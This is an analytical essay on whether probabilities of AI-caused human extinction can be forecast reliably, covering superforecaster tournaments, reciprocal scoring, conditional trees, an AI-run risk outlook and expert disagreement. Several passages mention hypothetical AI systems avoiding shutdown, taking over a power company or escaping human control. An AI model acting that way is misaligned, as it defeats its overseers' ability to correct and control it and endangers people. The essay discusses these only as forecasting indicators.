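Forecasters in the study of rounding made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. The end of 2100 is more than 350 times as far away. Tournament forecasters also find out within months whether they were wrong and can change their methods, but nobody has had that feedback on a forecast of human extinction.

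Tournament organizers choose questions that can be settled, usually with an official count, a price or an announcement. The events in these questions tend to belong to established processes, whose history makes them easier to forecast. A forecaster's record on these questions therefore overstates how well they would do on questions a tournament couldn't use.

Good forecasting habits help less when evidence is scarce. Frequent updating improves a forecast when useful news keeps arriving, and starting from base rates requires past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no amount of training will produce good forecasts where there is little useful evidence. Open-mindedness would still help, but an open-minded person with little evidence should mostly conclude that she does not know.

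Forecasters usually do best by starting from history and adjusting slightly, but Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that AI progress may be an exception. People who reason from one big idea usually forecast badly, but those whose big idea was that more computing power would keep producing better AI have done well. Some of the experts Alexander consulted saw no problem with the usual methods. They thought forecasters had made one large mistake about AI between 2022 and 2026 that showed up in many related questions.

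### Forecasts checked 25 years later

Tetlock was once very skeptical about long-range political forecasting. In *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner report that expert accuracy in his early research fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead. They knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and a few lucky hits.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gave long-range forecasters a better chance to show skill. It looked at two things that rarely change: which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chance of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022.

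Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than experts in other fields did, but specialists in borders had no such advantage in their own field. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with. So some people can forecast some things decades ahead, and their results over shorter periods are some evidence of which things those are.

The nuclear result is the best evidence for long-range forecasting skill, but it is a limited precedent for p(doom). Forecasters of proliferation can do well by comparing countries on whether their governments want a bomb and have the means to build one, while forecasters of human extinction have only one humanity to consider and no other cases to rank it against. The specialists also did better because they knew their subject. If the result carries over to AI at all, it supports listening to AI experts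 as well as to generalists with good forecasting records.

The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A ranking based on 25 years of forecasts could therefore depend on whether one very unlikely event happened, and extinction from AI would be such an event.

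Other evidence on long horizons is scarce. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts covering ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, few gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with, so a reader could not tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult. The forecasters also often had little incentive to be accurate. The review leaves open whether long-range forecasting works, because hardly anyone has tested it properly.

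### Paying people to predict each other

Researchers have proposed several ways to connect questions that resolve with those that don't. One is reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used. Suppose a participant's penalty is (*r* − *m*)², where *r* is her prediction and *m* is another group's median answer. If she believes the risk is 5% but expects that median to be 0.4%, she does best by predicting 0.4%.

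Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this leads people toward the truth only if two assumptions hold. More effort must bring forecasters closer to the right answer, and they must have no better way to predict each other than to work out that answer. A participant then expects the others to study the question carefully, so the best way to guess what they will find is to study it herself.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption because they think there is little evidence about extinction to find. The second has become weaker since the XPT published its results, because a new participant can now predict that the superforecasters' median will be near 0.38% without thinking about AI. If everyone does this, they will all score very well whether the true risk is 0.01% or 30%.

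Reciprocal scoring matched ordinary scoring in the COVID-19 research mentioned earlier, but those forecasters had cases, deaths and earlier policies to study. People who are good at predicting other forecasters also seem to do better on short-range questions, so reciprocal scores are a reasonable sign of diligence. But they cannot reveal an error that the whole group shares, which is the main worry with extinction forecasts.

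### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues tried to use conditional trees to connect catastrophe with events that people can observe sooner. These trees are simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on what happened before it. An expert starts from the catastrophe and names earlier events that would change how likely she thinks it is.

Take a tree with one indicator, such as whether an independent evaluator finds by 2030 that AI systems can avoid being shut down. If the indicator has probability *q*, and the risk of extinction is *a* if it happens and *b* if it does not, the overall risk is

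*p* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters both give the indicator a 20% chance. The first thinks extinction is 5% likely if the indicator event happens and 0.5% likely if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is 1.4%. The second puts those chances at 50% and 5%, so his overall estimate is 14%. In 2030 they will receive identical scores for *q*. Scores on even a hundred such indicators would not help researchers choose between 1.4% and 14%, because the forecasters disagree only about *a* and *b*, which nobody can score.

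A tree of forecasting questions can include indicators closer to the catastrophe, such as an AI system taking over a power company and keeping control for a week. A forecaster with a good record on such events would be much more credible on extinction. But these events are rare, and people will try hard to prevent them. The indicators that resolve often enough to build a record are mostly early ones, and the project with worried and skeptical forecasters found that early indicators would hardly change anyone's mind.

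### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The newest proposal is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* announced on September 11, 2026. It uses AI forecasters to estimate the risk of increasingly severe harms, from losses that have a realistic chance of happening soon to the death of a tenth of humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. For each question, AIRO publishes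 the median of their four probabilities.

The most severe level is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Institute asked LEAP's experts a similar question in May and June.

| Period | AIRO: caused by AI | LEAP experts: caused by AI | AIRO: any cause | LEAP experts: any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given | 0.04% | Not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | Not given |
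| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The AIRO figures date from September 10. They imply that the risk from AI is highest between 2030 and 2050, when it averages almost 0.3 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.13 points a year in the second half of the century.

The models' median for 2050 is three times the experts', but the models disagree with each other. Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050, which doesn't match the launch announcement, although his other two figures do. He may have looked at a later run. If so, a week or two of news, or random variation in the models' answers, changed an estimate of the risk over the next quarter of a century by at least a percentage point.

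Further changes in the median will be hard to interpret. When a company releases a better model, that model can replace one of the four, and the median may then move because of the replacement rather than any change in the danger. The Institute publishes each model's forecasts separately, so readers can at least check for this.

The Forecasting Research Institute justifies trusting the forecasts by pointing out that an AI model has matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. This is the same inference from skill on questions that resolve to skill on questions about catastrophe, applied to an AI model instead of superforecasters.

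### How accurate AI forecasters are

ForecastBench contains only questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. As Epoch AI explains, some questions come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates the others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, the US economy and share prices. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced the benchmark, expert forecasters clearly beat the best models.

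Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the meaning of the tie reported in July 2026, because the test compares new models with a fixed set of old human forecasts, made without the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. This is a fair complaint about the comparison with humans, since the Good Judgment Project's own experiments found that teams beat individuals. A more serious problem for AIRO is that few ForecastBench questions have resolved, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that those few are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

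Tournament results are mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) brings together 11 analyses by Metaculus. In each of four quarterly tournaments, the site's professional forecasters beat the AI systems by a large margin on the same questions, and they were still ahead of every individual system in May 2026. By September the gap had nearly closed. In the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, AI systems held first place and four other places in the top ten while the cup was still running, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

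In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of one company says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That would be extraordinary if true, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to report their results.

The results suggest that the best AI systems are now roughly as good as the best people at short-range questions. Telling the Future attributes much of this to how much research the systems can do. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on past frequencies. For a question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read the official results in Amharic. This advantage should shrink on questions about human extinction, because there are no past cases to look up.

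### Testing AI forecasters on harder questions

Researchers have begun to test whether AI forecasters' skill carries over to less ordinary questions. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

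AIRO depends partly on conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead (the median prediction was 176) and then estimates the risk if AI does better or worse than expected. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

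The increase may reflect careful reasoning about what more capable systems could do, but the models behind the 1.42 could also be raising their estimates without such reasoning. Alexander asked the Institute's experts what would happen if someone told an AI forecaster to assume that people who expect very rapid AI progress are right. They said the AI would just raise all its AI-related estimates without working out the consequences.

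The Institute is testing conditional forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. They could also create rare disasters and run the game for simulated centuries. A forecaster who failed at this would be hard to trust about the real world, but success would show skill only in a world with fixed, written rules.

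Alexander describes a more direct test of long-range skill, in which researchers would remove everything an AI knows about modern events and then ask it to predict them. An AI trained only on text from before 1950 could forecast the next 75 years, and researchers could score thousands of its answers immediately. They would have much less text to train on and would have to make sure that none of it contained later information, but no experiment with people could produce such a long record so quickly. The test would show whether accuracy over a few months predicts accuracy over decades. It still couldn't show whether forecasts of extinction are accurate, because extinction didn't happen in that period and the lowest probability would always score best.

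### Whether small losses can reveal large risks

AIRO also addresses the transfer problem with a ladder of harm thresholds. Besides catastrophes, the models forecast total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Deaths, illness or economic damage can meet each threshold. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which values a death at $2.2 million. A very expensive computer failure could therefore meet it even if nobody was hurt, so a forecast for that threshold is not a forecast that 100,000 people will die.

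Harford thinks the smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks". If the models proved well calibrated on smaller losses, that would be a better reason to trust them about an AI catastrophe than any number of forecasts about share prices. If smaller losses accumulated much faster than predicted, that would be a reason to take the larger risks more seriously.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, however, is roughly 800,000 times as deadly as an incident that kills a thousand people. Small incidents alone are not enough to determine how quickly the probability falls between those two sizes, as titotal found with terrorism. The causes may also differ. Criminals with AI tools could cause most of the billion-dollar losses, while a catastrophe might require AI systems that escape human control. In that case, even 20 years of perfect cybercrime forecasts from the models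 would provide little information about the risk of catastrophe. The most relevant incidents to watch are those in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions, because many people fear the same kind of failure on a larger scale.

The models' agreement with human forecasters would not be independent confirmation either, because the models learned from text that people wrote about AI risk and their web searches can turn up LEAP's results. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. The Forecasting Research Institute runs AIRO, but OpenAI and Anthropic trained all four of AIRO's first forecasters. That training may have affected how the models answer questions about the danger of their makers' products. Adding a model from a developer with no stake in either company would show whether the median depends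 on who trained the models, but it would not remove this problem.

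## Replies on disagreement, bias and public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor raise three further objections that no one could answer with a forecasting record. They say that estimates of extinction risk differ too much to be useful, that the people who make them probably overestimate the risk, and that a government is not justified in restricting people's freedom on the basis of these estimates.

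### How far apart the estimates are

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares an AI expert and a superforecaster who took part in the XPT. The AI expert was more worried than three-quarters of the other AI experts and put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12%. The superforecaster was less worried than three-quarters of the other superforecasters and gave an estimate too close to zero to see on a graph. Their estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, although participants in the tournament had spent months trying to persuade each other.

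This comparison takes the worried end of one group and the unworried end of the other. Typical estimates in the two groups differed by only about a factor of eight. But Hanania describes a 2022 chart on which experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. For that spread, the median is about 3% and the average about 14%, and a journalist could honestly report either. Hanania thinks outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts disagree too much for outsiders to rely on them.

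### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its 22 participants made the forecasts for 2100 and the next thousand years discussed earlier. Of the 11 skeptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 people in the concerned group were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

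For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They were forecasting the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned group |
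|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still 167 times as high at the end. If each group had considered the other as reliable as itself, both would have moved to about 12.5%. Many participants said even their small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. People selected for extreme answers also tend to give milder ones when asked again, so some movement toward the middle was likely anyway.

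The Institute considered several explanations for the gap and found moderate evidence against laziness and misunderstanding, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that human survival requires many things to go right.

The two sides also largely agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

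The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader objected that this counts as a general difference in outlook only if they trust such arguments on other subjects too, and that otherwise it may be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, while a skeptic can point to the past. A third agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people selected for their accuracy. The Institute would like to test whether the same people disagree about theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether those who trust such arguments forecast better or worse.

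Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who described their experience said someone had changed their mind, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had run studies together and learned under which conditions each side's theory held. The participants in the AI project had no experiment to run, and most of their short-term questions will not have answers until 2030.

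### Whether the spread means the evidence is weak

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI extinction mostly reflect what forecasters already believed, because little evidence exists that could change their minds. The collaboration fits this suspicion well. Hickman, who worked on the project, replies that estimates naturally depend on what people have observed and how they interpret it, so people with different worldviews will give different numbers. She compares a crowd's forecast to a combination of several models.

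*Why They Disagree* (2025) supports part of her reply. It used an algorithm to compare what optimists and pessimists about AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. Evidence could in principle settle such a disagreement. But combining the two groups' models would improve a forecast only if their errors partly cancel, and nobody can check whether they do.

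Liron Shapira rejects the critics' argument more completely. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), he responded to an interview with Kapoor and called the essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". To a Bayesian, a record of past asteroid impacts and an argument about AI are both evidence for revising a credence, though one may be much stronger than the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

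odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no catastrophe is coming.

Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a worried person at 25% both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The skeptic should move to about 1% and the worried person to 77%. They agree about the evidence, yet they are now 76 percentage points apart instead of 25. Bringing both of them above 99% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. The participants' failure to converge therefore shows that they had no evidence nearly strong enough to overcome their different starting points, though they may still have had useful evidence.

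The skeptics and the concerned group differ most in their priors, which Bayes' rule does not supply. Shapira's charge also only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that unique events can have probabilities. Their complaint, which a consistent Bayesian can share, is that almost any probability of AI extinction is compatible with the evidence.

A policymaker could ask for a range instead of a single number. In CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, Lohn imagines a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The "belief" that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one. The "plausibility" is 4/6, because up to four sides could have one. The wide gap between the two shows the policymaker how much is unknown, which a single figure would hide. But to decide whether to take an even bet on a star, she still has to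 estimate how many of the unseen sides have one. If she thinks each is as likely as not to have one, her chance of winning is 5/12, or about 42%, and she should decline.

### Reasons to think the estimates are too high

Averaging many forecasts does not remove an error that most of the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor think such an error is likely in forecasts of AI extinction risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Within AI safety, they say, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment to the cause. They also think the forecasting community overlaps so much with effective altruism that it probably attracts people who already worry about extinction. A few elections would reveal that a group of election forecasters favored incumbents, but no result will expose a similar bias about extinction.

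In September 2026, Talking Points Memo made fun of current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who introduce themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "an over 10% guy". Harford points out that people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention and build a reputation. A number that someone posts for these reasons may differ from the one she would bet on.

A survey of AI safety researchers can produce high risk estimates even if nobody exaggerates, if people who think the risk is high are more likely to join the field. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about AI, and 900 conclude that the risk is 1% while 100 conclude that it is 20%. If 5% of the first group and half of the second go to work on AI safety, the field will have 45 people who say 1% and 50 who say 20%. Its median will be 20%, compared with 1% among everyone who studied the arguments. A survey of the field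 would be a poor guide to what informed people think. The 20% estimate could still be right if the 100 understood the arguments better than the 900.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the XPT participants who worried most about AI also gave higher probabilities to a catastrophe with no obvious connection to it, which is some evidence of a general pessimism. The paper concludes that the experts were probably too pessimistic, because pessimists are more likely to study catastrophes and may never learn from their work that they are wrong, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic lose points when they are wrong. The groups had also exchanged arguments before making their final forecasts, so the experts' special knowledge should no longer explain the difference between their forecasts.

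Superforecasters get corrective feedback only on questions that resolve, and their forecasts of AI benchmark results were too cautious. The experts may also have struggled to pass on their specialist knowledge in a few months of debate over 59 questions.

### Reasons to think they are too low

The XPT's superforecasters had a median estimate of only 0.38%, which is surprising if forecasters as a group lean toward high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even this may be a vast overestimate. They may be right, but by that reasoning no estimate above zero could count against their suspicion that forecasters lean high, so they would need another way to test it.

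Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an impressive record on ordinary questions, has published much higher estimates than the XPT's superforecasters. Critics could say that people who join such a team tend to be worried about AI already. Defenders of the higher figures could say that the superforecasters assume too readily that the world changes slowly. Both explanations are plausible. Although both groups are proven forecasters, their estimates are too far apart for both to be close to the truth.

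The adversarial collaboration partly tested the critics' theory. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the skeptics' median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. It should have risen much more if the arguments for AI risk were convincing to anyone who studied them. This is some evidence that starting views matter more than the arguments. But the Institute had chosen these people because they were skeptical, so the result shows only that the arguments fail to persuade skeptics. A better test would randomly assign people with no opinion to spend 80 hours on the subject.

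Some errors would make estimates too low. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should put the risk higher than it first appears, because if one layer fails, the others are more likely to fail too. In an invented example, four independent layers that each have a 50% chance of failing give a 6% risk. If each of the other three has an 80% chance of failing once the first has failed, the risk is 26%.

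People may also avoid the subject because they are afraid of what they would conclude. The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he put off reading about the danger because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he didn't want. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did little about it. This is only one person's recollection, but the critics' evidence for group identity is not much more systematic.

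Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for this less persuasive than those for overestimation, and decline to discuss them because people use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions. They say that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", and that anyone who wants to restrict others must answer the suspicion that their estimate is too high.

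### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor base the asymmetry on the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". Political philosophers call this idea public reason and associate it especially with John Rawls. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want officials to be able to explain a forecast to the people who would lose out from a ban on open models. They ask for less justification when the stakes are lower, as when a government prepares for economic disruption.

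*red teaming existential risk from ai* recommends dismissing low-confidence long-range forecasts. But low confidence in a 5% estimate is not a reason to replace it with zero, because the true risk could also be 20%.

In a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides. He found the critics too confident that restrictions would increase the risk. He thought this left the choice open, but didn't make restrictions right. Hickman also objects to the word "negligible" and asks how much restrictions would raise the risk.

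Scott Alexander describes a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that all possible futures with AI are distant, including extinction. Alexander imagines that people have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long. Listing 100 things that might happen next, only one of which is the death of everyone, would not make the chance of that outcome 1%. He argues that being very uncertain about the aliens is a reason to worry about them.

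Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison also used aliens, but they existed only in an unsupported prediction, while Alexander's starship is already visible. AI falls somewhere between the two because powerful systems exist and are improving quickly, but nobody has seen one that could take control from humanity. The comparison a reader finds fairer will depend largely on how dangerous she already thinks AI is.

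The critics do not quite commit Alexander's fallacy. They never argue that AI is safe because the risk is unknown, and they want governments to act in ways that help across a range of risk estimates. They can also answer Englander's objection to their argument about the burden of proof. A government could decline to restrict AI because nobody has justified the restriction, without claiming that the restriction would make extinction more likely.

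The burden of proof may not always belong with the people who want restrictions. A company must show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it. Someone could argue that AI developers should likewise have to show that the risk they create is small, because they expose other people to it without their consent. Reasonable people can reject the belief that the risk is negligible as well as the belief that it is 10%. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug company can run a trial, while an AI company has no equivalent test for extinction.

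A government might avoid some of this dispute by relying on a lower estimate that more people accept. Many of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, although their median was only 0.12%. That is just above the 0.1% at which the earlier $1 billion measure becomes worthwhile, so an official could defend the measure without asking anyone to believe the experts' 3%. She would still have to show that the measure works, and people who put the risk close to zero, as a quarter of the XPT's superforecasters did, could still object. Policies that cost more or restrict people more would need a higher estimate to justify them, and fewer people would accept it.

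### The argument in autumn 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they did not answer Englander or Hickman in their new introduction. They contrasted estimates of extinction risk with "almost every other quantitative forecast that we encounter", arguing that only the others have a validated model or method behind them. The contrast is somewhat too sharp, since superforecasters often have no model for a political question either. They do have a method that earlier results support, but those results don't extend to extinction.

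In a post on the same problem a few weeks later, Gowers says he is far too uncertain to defend any particular view of the risk. Even so, he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had founded in September. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million.

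His calculation does not require an estimate of the total risk if he means a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If he means a thousandth of the total risk, and that risk is 1%, the expected number would be about 82,000. Either way, he needs to know whether mathematicians could achieve such a reduction, and he does not say how anyone would measure it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to object to Tsimerman's decision, because they allow private individuals to use such estimates and his decision restricts nobody else. But Gowers reports that Tsimerman expects an international treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than mathematical research, especially in the short term. Such a treaty would bind companies and researchers who think the danger is imaginary, and Gowers's estimate of lives saved would give them no reason to accept it.
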